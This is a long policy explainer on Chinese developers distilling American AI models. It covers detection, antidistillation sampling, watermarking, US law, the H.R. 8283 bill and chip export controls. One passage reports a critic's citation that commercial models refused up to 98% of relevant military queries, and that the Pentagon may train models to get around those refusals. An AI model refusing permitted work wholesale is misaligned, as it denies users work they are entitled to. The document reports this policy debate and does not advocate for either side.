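Once a Chinese developer publishes its weights, other companies can use whatever the model learned from American models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how American startups can't train competing models on GPT's or Claude's answers without breaking the terms of use, but can legally learn from a Chinese model that may have been trained on those answers. Lambert says Nvidia distilled much of its latest Nemotron family from Chinese open-weight models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, also found prominent American developers building products on these models.

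American companies therefore get some of the benefit of Chinese copying and of original Chinese work, such as DeepSeek's memory savings. But so does every other Chinese developer. Even if Anthropic blocked all of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba could still download and learn from Moonshot's published models.

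## Can developers or new laws stop distillation?

Developers can make distillation slower, more expensive and easier to detect, but they probably can't stop it while they sell answers to millions of customers. Existing American law gives developers few good ways to pursue a company in China. A bill in Congress would name and punish foreign distillers, but it had not become law by mid-November 2026. The main trade penalty that the bill's supporters want to use has applied to Z.AI, one of the accused companies, for almost two years, and Z.AI has kept pace with its Chinese rivals in that time.

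### Finding and blocking distillers

A developer can check who its customers are before giving them access, by asking for a company registration, a matching payment card or a government ID. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required a government ID from organizations that want to use some of its most advanced models through its *API*, the interface that lets outside software send requests to a model. Such checks make false accounts harder to open, and they burden a distiller who needs thousands of accounts much more than a customer who needs one. It's hard to say how much distillation they prevent, because nobody can count the accounts that distillers decided not to open. Honest customers give up some privacy, and those without the right documents can't get access.

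Developers can also monitor how customers behave. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large company.

Distillers are rare, so even an accurate detector raises many false alarms. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them belonging to distillers, and its detector catches 95% of the distillers' accounts while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 23,750 distillers' accounts and 99,750 honest customers' accounts, so about four in five flagged accounts will belong to honest customers. If the developer cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, that share will still be about 30%. The developer therefore needs evidence that links accounts, such as shared payment methods, before it closes them.

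Monitoring does catch some campaigns, such as MiniMax's, but it didn't prevent the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

Companies can also warn one another about network addresses they have linked to a distiller, which may help others recognize the same operation. Reports from other companies helped Anthropic identify the campaigns it disclosed in February. In April, however, companies were sharing little because they weren't sure what antitrust law allowed, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. More sharing would make mistakes more harmful, since a wrongly accused customer could lose access to every leading model at once.

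### Making the answers harder to learn from

Many developers hide or summarize their models' reasoning traces, which weakens distillation but doesn't prevent it. This also keeps customers from seeing where the reasoning went wrong, and they often pay for text they can't read.

According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), Anthropic added a "preserved thinking" function in October 2026 that stops customers from changing a conversation's history. It is meant to make reasoning harder to extract. This may inconvenience some honest customers, because software companies also edit histories for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long conversation to save money.

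A more ambitious defense changes the answers themselves. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) introduced one version in *Antidistillation Sampling*. The developer keeps a small model as a stand-in for the distiller's student. For each possible next token i, it estimates how much worse the stand-in would do on a set of test problems after training on that token. If p_i is the token's ordinary probability and h_i is the estimated harm, the teacher picks its next token using the adjusted probabilities

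p′_i = p_i e^(λh_i) / Σ_j p_j e^(λh_j)

where λ sets the strength of the defense. At λ = 0 nothing changes.

Suppose the teacher normally uses one wording 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and that the first would help the student (h = −1) while the second would hurt it (h = 1). At λ = 0.5, the teacher uses the second wording 64% of the time. A reader would hardly notice one such change, but a reasoning trace can contain thousands of tokens.

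Savani and colleagues tested the method on math problems. Students learned much less from the altered traces than from ordinary ones, even when the teacher's accuracy was about the same. The defense worked even though the stand-in and the real student were different models. But stronger settings also made the teacher's answers worse. All the models were small, so the results may not carry over to a frontier model that writes software or runs an agent.

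Researchers have since tried to reduce the harm to honest users. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), for example, focuses on distillers who concentrate their queries on one valuable skill. Most customers ask about many things, so a defense that affects only concentrated querying would not affect them. A software company that asks only about code would be harder to distinguish from a distiller.

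The agencies recommend altering answers only for suspected distillers, but the false-alarm calculation shows that many suspects could be honest. An honest customer using the model to fix a payroll program would get subtly worse answers without knowing it, whereas a customer whose account has been closed can at least complain. The benefit is also uncertain, because the agencies say Chinese developers already check the answers they collect for tampering.

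### Could a watermark prove distillation?

A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that a developer hides in its model's text. It could help prove distillation, though it doesn't prevent it. In a common design, a secret key splits the possible next tokens into halves, and the model slightly favors one half. In ordinary text, about 50% of tokens are favored. If 600 of 1,000 tokens are favored, the excess is 6.3 standard deviations, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion texts.

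Watermarking doesn't seem to make replies much worse for honest users. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google tried its watermark on about 20 million Gemini replies, and users rated them about as highly as unmarked ones.

A student model trained on watermarked text inherits a faint version of the watermark. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) detected it with high confidence when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked and they had access to the student's weights. Since most leading Chinese models are open-weight, this kind of test might provide the evidence missing from the dispute over Kimi K3.

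But copied answers may make up much less than 5% of a frontier developer's data. A company could also pick up the watermark innocently, by training on public web pages that contain Claude's answers. Anthropic could rule out most such cases by using a separate watermark key for suspected accounts, because Claude's answers to those accounts are less likely to end up on the public web.

### Why existing law fits poorly

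**Contract law.** Terms of use that forbid distillation are private contracts, and the other party may be a reseller using a false name. Even if an American company identifies the developer behind the reseller and wins in an American court, Chinese courts only occasionally enforce American judgments.

**Computer-fraud law.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or going beyond the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to obtain information doesn't break this law by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who trains a model on Claude's answers is in a similar position. A distiller who returns under a false name after Anthropic has closed its accounts has a weaker defense, but prosecutors would still have trouble reaching suspects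 in China.

**Trade-secret law.** A developer suing under the Defend Trade Secrets Act must show that it took reasonable steps to keep information secret and that someone acquired, disclosed or used it improperly. A closed model's weights are secret, but a distiller gets only the model's answers, which the developer sells to anyone who pays. The act says that reverse engineering is not an improper means of acquiring a secret but that misrepresentation is, so a distiller's use of false accounts would help the developer's case. The developer would still have to identify a secret that the answers revealed.

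**Copyright law.** American copyright protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). An answer written entirely by Claude or GPT therefore probably has no copyright. Even if it does, OpenAI's terms give the customer any rights OpenAI has in the text.

*How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) concludes that computer-fraud and trade-secret laws are probably not enough against large, state-backed distillation campaigns.

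American developers are also poorly placed to sue over distillation, because they trained their own models on other people's work without permission. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, points out that several face lawsuits from media organizations and artists over this. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could legally train on books it had bought but not keep a library of pirated ones, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. If copyright law lets a developer train on a novel without the author's consent, it can hardly forbid another developer to train on a chatbot's answers. The American companies have a better case against the false accounts and evasion of blocks that distillers use to get those answers, although the pirated books weaken their position there too.

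### What the White House has promised

The White House sent its 23 April 2026 memo on foreign distillation, NSTM-4, to the heads of federal departments and agencies. Defense One (2026) reported that the memo named no companies.

In the memo, which Just Security quotes, the government promises to tell American developers what it knows about distillers and their tactics, help the companies coordinate their defenses, and work with them on best practices. It also promises to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign distillers accountable.

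The first three promises led fairly directly to the September advisory, which named six companies and recommended defenses. The fourth is vague. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, urges the White House to say which legal powers it would use and how it would enforce them. The State Department acted quickly diplomatically. On 24 April it reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent a formal message to Beijing.

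### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, two Republican members of the House from Michigan, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, or H.R. 8283, on 15 April 2026. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to build or improve another model. The extraction must also meet at least one of three conditions:

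- It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials.
- It breaks terms of use that specifically forbid using the outputs to build or improve another model.

The bill's definition is broad enough to cover distillation, even though the preamble mentions model weights among the things attackers acquire and distillation doesn't give anyone the teacher model's weights.

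The government could infer a developer's purpose from the volume and timing of the requests, their concentration on particular skills, the use of coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. It wouldn't have to show that the developer trained a finished model on the answers. American companies already have much of this evidence. Anthropic, for example, linked MiniMax's requests to MiniMax's public product plans.

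Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department would have to identify the attackers and the foreign resellers that knowingly provide them with accounts. The Commerce Department would send the findings to two congressional committees 30 days later, in an unclassified report that could have a classified annex, and update it each year for three years. Three consequences could follow:

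| Consequence | Who could face it | Automatic? |
|---|---|---|
| Public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" | anyone the government finds has conducted or directed an attack in the past year | yes |
| Entity List | attackers and resellers that act after the first assessment, and companies they own at least 50% of | no, a committee of agencies votes |
| Freezing of assets and a ban on dealings with Americans | any attacker or reseller the government identifies | no, the president decides |

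These time limits would exclude much of the conduct that prompted the bill. If it became law in December 2026, the first assessment would be due around June 2027, and a one-year window would barely reach the end of Alibaba's alleged campaign. DeepSeek's alleged distillation in 2024 and 2025 would fall well outside it. The required Entity List vote covers only later attacks, so the bill mainly threatens developers that continue such attacks. The president could still impose sanctions for past conduct, and BIS can already add companies to the Entity List.

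#### Has the House passed it?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43–0 on 22 April, but the records available from spring and early summer show no approval beyond the committee. The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, listed passage by the full House as pending, and Congress Docket's page of the same title showed no later action in June. An article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu reported in July that the House had passed the bill, but it probably confused the committee with the full House. Hansen (2026) was still urging the bill's passage in mid-November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

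Huizenga has also tried to attach the measure to the NDAA, the annual defense bill. The June text, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), keeps the same definition but puts Commerce rather than State in charge of the assessment and the list. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA by mid-October. It isn't clear whether the final NDAA will include Huizenga's measure.

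### What critics and supporters say about the bill

Maldonado supports the bill but wants Congress to narrow it. She objects to federal sanctions that depend on terms of use, which differ between companies, change often, and forbid some harmless conduct. She would allow sanctions only for deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

The text partly answers this objection by requiring that the customer break a term that specifically forbids training on the outputs. But a company could still widen the reach of federal sanctions by rewriting its terms, which needn't distinguish between competitors and graduate students.

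The risk to research falls mainly on foreign researchers. The bill targets "foreign persons", so an American university wouldn't be listed. A French or Japanese team could be, because the bill treats any foreign person who attempts a model extraction attack as an "entity of concern", wherever they live. A team that repeated the *s1* experiment, in which Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 reasoning traces from Gemini, would fit that definition if the teacher model's terms forbade such training. Maldonado wants explicit protection for academic research, security testing and open-source development. The sponsors' text calls authorized training a legitimate research method, but this helps only researchers who have the owner's permission.

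Maldonado also fears that the government would blacklist companies mostly on the word of their American competitors. The bill as introduced sets no standard of proof and gives the accused no hearing before publication. It also bars the government from publishing a developer's confidential information without permission, so the public might never see the main evidence. Maldonado proposes a public summary of the evidence for each listing. This is a sensible request, because the September advisory wrongly said that DeepSeek had used two models before their release.

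Just Security views the process more favorably, because agencies already base sanctions and Entity List decisions on records that the public can't see, and a report to Congress with annual updates would be an improvement. It also supports letting the president choose whether to impose sanctions, since automatic penalties would leave nothing to negotiate over. The president could then withhold sanctions if a Chinese developer stopped its campaigns and closed its account networks.

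Huizenga makes a broader argument, telling a Michigan radio station that distillation is a new frontier of Chinese economic coercion and intellectual-property theft, according to WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*. This explains why he wants a law, but it doesn't address critics' concerns about how the government would identify offenders. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill would close a loophole in chip export controls, because Chinese companies can distill American models instead of training their own. That overstates the case, because although distillation lets a developer do more with its chips, the developer still needs many of them to train a base model and run reinforcement learning.

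Maldonado adds that the American government should explain its own practices. The Defense Department wants AI models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military work, and she cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98% of relevant military queries. That gives the department a reason to use training to get around the refusals. When the government has licensed the model, she considers such training different from distillation through false accounts, but she wants the distinction written into law.

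### A bill for voluntary guidance

In October 2026, Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides proposed a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models. The bill would also set up a forum of companies and government bodies to write voluntary standards for using AI in cyber defense.

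Harrigan told Johnson he was worried that China was deliberately staying six to 12 months behind. He said China could copy American models for 5% to 10% of the cost, wait for the American market to falter, and then spend heavily to overtake the United States. The strategy is conceivable, but a shortage of advanced chips would also explain why Chinese companies spend less. Whitesides argued more simply that every month of delay for China gives the United States another month to build safeguards.

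Guidance could help smaller American developers that lack security teams as large as Anthropic's or OpenAI's. It also carries less risk of punishing the wrong company. But the standards would be voluntary, so a developer that fears losing customers could ignore them, and Chinese distillers would face no new penalty.

### Would the Entity List work?

IAPS, Just Security and Hansen all favor putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, or at least considering it. BIS had not listed any of them over distillation by mid-October, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. Just Security recommends starting with the Entity List and moving to financial sanctions if the campaigns continue. IAPS also suggests using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which provides for sanctions on foreigners who commit or benefit from significant trade-secret theft. Using that law would raise the same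 question of whether a model's answers contain a trade secret.

A listing restricts a company's purchases from the United States, but it doesn't stop anyone from opening a false account or Americans from downloading the company's models. BIS listed Z.AI, then called Zhipu, in January 2025 over its alleged help to the Chinese military. Since then, Z.AI has still led other Chinese developers on Epoch AI's index at times, and the agencies say it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. It might have done even better without the listing, and because BIS had listed it for other reasons, it had little to gain by avoiding distillation.

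Alibaba has more to lose because it does business around the world and is listed on the New York Stock Exchange. A ban on dealings with Americans would hurt it far more than losing some imports, but would also hurt American companies. Just Security warns that such a ban would affect payments, hosting and licensing, and create legal problems for American firms with products built on Chinese open-weight models. Even an Entity List designation would force American cloud companies to screen their customers more carefully.

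China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures after the September advisory. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that the warning applied to American attempts to constrain Chinese models. The ministry didn't have to specify a response in AI, because China has other sources of leverage.

In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, much as H.R. 8283 would do for distillers. Ten days later, China announced broad export controls on rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. After Trump and Xi met that October, each side suspended its measure for a year. Listing a single developer might provoke a smaller response, but a measure meant to protect Anthropic and OpenAI could still hurt American carmakers and defense companies.

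## Have chip export controls slowed Chinese developers?

Export controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, though nobody knows by how much. The controls have left them with far fewer advanced chips than they want, which limits how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve. But Chinese developers have still trained models within months of the frontier, partly because they kept getting chips through legal sales and smuggling, and kept renting data centers abroad. The rule BIS issued in November 2026 is mainly an attempt to stop the rentals.

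### Which chips need a license?

BIS rates a chip mainly by its *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H200, for example, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, but the bit length is half as large, so the TPP is the same.

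Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need a license. Because a buyer could link many weaker chips together, BIS also looks at *performance density*, the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needs a license if its density is at least 5.92. A lower tier of controls begins at a TPP of 2,400.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Sales to China |
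|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,000 | license needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3,350 | on sale until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | on sale until April 2025, then only with a license |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | case-by-case licenses since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | still banned |

The seller applies for the license, and both the destination and the buyer matter. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send controlled chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to its Singapore office. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance dated 31 May 2026 that this requirement still applied. Companies had asked because BIS had stopped enforcing a later, overlapping rule, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explained in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

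### From the first controls to the H200

The first controls, in October 2022, were easy to design around. They covered chips that had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connection, kept the same processing power, and sold the resulting A800 and H800 in China for about a year. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which were legal when Nvidia sold them.

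In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a performance density test, which brought both chips under the controls. It also added the worldwide headquarters requirement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP is just under 2,400.

The Trump administration has changed direction several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. That July, Nvidia said officials had assured it that licenses would be granted. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, objected that the H20 had "played a significant role" in the rise of companies like DeepSeek, as quoted in Wccftech's *House CCP Committee's Chair NVIDIA's H20 is a powerful chip*.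 But DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, so if the H20 helped with those models, it was probably by running them for users.

In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect the next month by changing the license policy from presumed denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip needs a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X fall within those limits, but Blackwell does not.

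The exporter must certify that the sales won't delay American orders, and it can send China no more than half the volume it sells to US customers. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other places (Federal Register, 2026).

### How could Chinese companies rent chips they couldn't buy?

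Export law covers transfers of goods, software and technology. If a Malaysian company bought H100s, installed them in Malaysia and let a Chinese developer use them over the internet, the developer received only the results. BIS said in 2009 and repeated in 2014 that selling computing capacity this way wasn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent thousands of chips abroad without the license it would have needed to buy one.

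The November rule leaves most of that legal position in place and attaches a license requirement to the chips instead. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows the chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data center takes on such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs the license. BIS will consider applications case by case, so Washington can tighten or relax the rule, or bargain with it, without rewriting it.

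"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 2.8 million H800-hours, or about five months on 760 H800s. The threshold is therefore low enough to affect anyone training a model of V3's size in one place.

The limit is less of an obstacle to serving users than to training a large model, because separate sites can answer different users' questions, while training requires chips that constantly exchange results. The limit applies to one data center or to a group that shares its work over a network, so several unconnected sites could apparently each stay below it.

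The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks the next video on TikTok. The exemption spares ordinary online shops and social networks, but the chips that run these systems can also train a language model. A data center operator claiming the exemption for a customer such as ByteDance would have to know what that customer was running on the operator's machines.

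#### The five added countries

Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil require a separate license, whatever the buyer's nationality. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore still equip a data center in Malaysia without this license, but it needs the other license if it rents significant compute to Alibaba.

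BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system. It also formally rescinded the Biden administration's January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for exports to most of the world but was never enforced.

#### Chips that Chinese companies design themselves

A Chinese company can design its own AI chip and pay a *foundry*, a factory that makes chips for other companies, to produce it. Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that any advanced processor made with 16- or 14-nanometer technology or better is a controlled AI chip. (Smaller numbers generally mean newer technology.) JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* describes three ways to overcome that presumption:

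- A designer on a US-approved list attests that the chip is below the performance limit.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and verifies the number of transistors.
- An approved packaging company verifies the number of transistors.

The usual limit was 30 billion transistors. The Korean newspaper ET News reports that designers without US approval relied on the transistor counts, and that the new rule is meant to stop Chinese-owned shell companies in Southeast Asia from splitting an AI chip into pieces that fall under the limit (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). Designers based in China, Russia, other countries of concern or the five added countries, or with a parent company there, can now use only the approved list. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that this list includes Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, but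 no company from mainland China.

Foundries reacted within days. The Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest foundry, stopped affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer had a US license, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometer process. TSMC's Chinese customers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometer chips without the fast memory and advanced packaging that AI chips need. Samsung told some Chinese customers that it would pause deliveries of certain processors while it applied for licenses, Caixin reported.

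#### What took effect, and when?

Almost all of the rule took effect when the government published it on 19 November.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The data-center license, the five-country license and the foundry changes take effect |
| 19 December 2026 | A grace period ends for certain shipments that were already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
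| 17 February 2027 | Data centers that already served Chinese companies on this scale must have a license to continue |

The rule gives the last 90-day period to existing data centers, but *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as time for companies with pending chip sales to get licenses. Data centers that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", which is milder than an order to switch off the machines. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so data-center owners may challenge them.

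#### Did Nvidia's scandal change the policy?

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had run Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the company also rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

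The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited", and officials are unlikely to have drafted 132 pages in a few days. On 19 November, while the administration was under pressure, the House Foreign Affairs Committee took the unusual step of publishing detailed figures on licenses for chip sales to China. These figures are among the best evidence of how the controls work.

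### How many chips does China get?

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked for permission to ship over 3.4 million advanced chips to China. The Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Sellers may have asked for more than their customers would have bought, but Chinese companies appear to have wanted several times as many chips as the department approved.

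Few of the approved chips have reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the quantity was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Several large Chinese internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each. Even if five companies received that many, the total would be only 6% of the number approved. Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China.

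The shortfall doesn't show that Chinese developers have enough chips, because they may want H200s badly while their own government keeps orders down. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents H200s weren't permitted, and Beijing has pressed companies to buy Chinese chips instead. American conditions on the sales were another obstacle, so it is hard to separate the effect of Washington's restrictions from that of Beijing's.

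Smuggling fills part of the gap. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China illegally in the three months after the April 2025 restriction on the H20. These amounts matter to a developer that needs a few thousand chips, but they are small compared with 3.4 million. It is also hard to build a very large training cluster from smuggled chips, because they arrive in batches and without the maker's support.

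China's production of AI chips is growing from a low base. Kessler estimated in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce at most 200,000 that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. A 910C does roughly four-fifths as many operations per second as an H200, so the planned output equals about 470,000 H200s. Sellers would have supplied nearly twice as much if they had used all the American licenses. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and they are short of the fast memory that AI chips use. American-led export controls contribute to both problems.

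### Do the controls hurt training or serving?

Export controls affect both training and serving users, but how much depends on the chip. Training is mostly limited by how many operations a chip can perform per second. Generating an answer requires reading the model's weights from memory for every token, so memory bandwidth often matters more. An H20 has only 15% of an H200's total processing performance (TPP) but 83% of its bandwidth. This makes it poor for training but good for serving users, which is a weakness in a control based mainly on TPP.

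Reinforcement learning (RL) makes the distinction less useful, because most of the time in RL goes to generating the model's attempts at problems. Chips that are good at serving are therefore also good for much of RL. As developers put more of their training budgets into RL, a chip like the H20 becomes more valuable to them.

Chinese developers have complained about chip shortages for years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been a problem for the company, but the ban on advanced chips was. In its V3.2 report, DeepSeek attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to training with less compute than the leading closed models used. These statements are fairly credible, since a company gains little by telling customers that its product is weaker.

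The shortage also affects customers. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen, said that delivering services used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. The same month, Z.AI cut daily sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their previous level because it had too few chips. A developer short of compute has to choose between serving its customers and experimenting on its next model. This trade-off may do more harm than any delay to a single training run, because it slows the research that later models depend on.

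It is hard to tell from this evidence how many months the controls have set Chinese developers back. Chinese models trailed by about seven months on average from 2023 to 2025 and by less in early 2026, while the controls were getting stricter on paper. The controls may do little, or their effects may be slow to appear because chips work for years after a company buys them. DeepSeek, for example, could still use its legal H800s long after BIS banned them. Lambert and Brand also think Chinese developers' access to smuggled and offshore chips grew in the months before Kimi K3 came out. If they are right, the gap narrowed while more chips were getting around the controls, which suggests that stricter enforcement would have made a difference. A wider gap in 2027, with the rentals restricted, would be better evidence that the controls work than anything available so far.

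### Do the controls do more harm than good?

A common objection to export controls is that they push Chinese companies to buy from Chinese suppliers, who then get the money and experience to catch up. In line with this, Caixin expects the November rule to hurt China's model developers but benefit its makers of AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing was subsidizing a domestic chip industry long before 2022 and wouldn't have stopped if Nvidia had stayed in the market. In support of their argument, Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H200 when Washington offered it, even though it was better than Huawei's chip. New factories also take time to build, even when demand is high. Chinese designers who lose access to TSMC now have to compete with Huawei for limited capacity at home, so the foundry provisions will probably reduce China's supply of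 AI chips for the next year or two, even if they strengthen its foundries later. The relative importance of these effects depends on when the most dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who expects it within three years has reason to accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s in exchange for a smaller supply of chips now.

The controls also cost American and allied companies sales, though the loss on AI chips is smaller than it looks as long as buyers elsewhere will take whatever Nvidia and TSMC can make. The foundry changes could do more unintended harm. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, warns that they also threaten chips for phones, televisions and cars, because 16- and 14-nanometer technology is about a decade old. Apple's A17 Pro phone chip has 19 billion transistors, well under the old limit of 30 billion. A Chinese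 phone chip with that many transistors could previously have passed on its transistor count, but it now needs a license. BIS could add harmless Chinese designers to the approved list, but it would then have to trust those designers.

Export controls can end up rewarding smugglers if honest companies obey them and smugglers evade them. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but the case was still open in November 2026. Controls can still work despite some smuggling if they make chips more expensive and keep clusters small. A more damaging criticism is that the US government weakened its own policy. Chris McGuire, a former US official, pointed out that over 30% of the chips in the licensing data were for companies that the Pentagon calls Chinese military companies. He described the chips as shipped, but the figures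 are for approvals. Tencent alone had approval for 150,000.

### Does a chip shortage encourage distillation?

A developer with few chips has more to gain from training on the answers of another company's model. In Alibaba's own comparison, distillation gave a small model better math scores than reinforcement learning did, with a tenth of the GPU time. If a company can't buy more chips at any price, that saving is worth more to it than the price of the GPU time.

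But companies distill even when they have plenty of chips. Nvidia, which makes them, distilled much of its Nemotron family from Chinese models. Xu's account of Chinese developers also suggests that they copy partly because they lack good training data, which more H200s wouldn't supply. Relaxing the controls therefore probably wouldn't end unauthorized distillation. Alibaba's case doesn't settle the question, because although it had approval for 75,000 chips around the time of its alleged distillation campaign against Claude, hardly any chips had reached China.

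Distillation weakens chip controls because it lets a developer do more with the same compute. But it multiplies what the developer's chips can do and doesn't replace them, so a developer that loses half its chips can do half as much, with or without distillation. Chip controls therefore remain effective against a company that distills, although that company starts from a better position.

Copying also can't provide the chips to serve millions of users. It helps indirectly, because a small student model that has learned one skill well needs fewer chips to run than a large model. But a developer that wants to offer a general model as large as Kimi K3 needs the same amount of hardware whether or not it copied from another model.

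### What might Congress add?

Several bills would make chip controls stricter or harder for a president to relax, but none had become law by mid-November 2026.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee says the **AI OVERWATCH Act** would let Congress oversee advanced chip sales to adversaries, as it does arms sales (*Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*). The committee approved the bill 42–2 in January, weeks after Trump agreed to sell the H200 (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). ArcaMax reported that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, opposed the bill and shared a post saying it would handicap the president in dealing with China.

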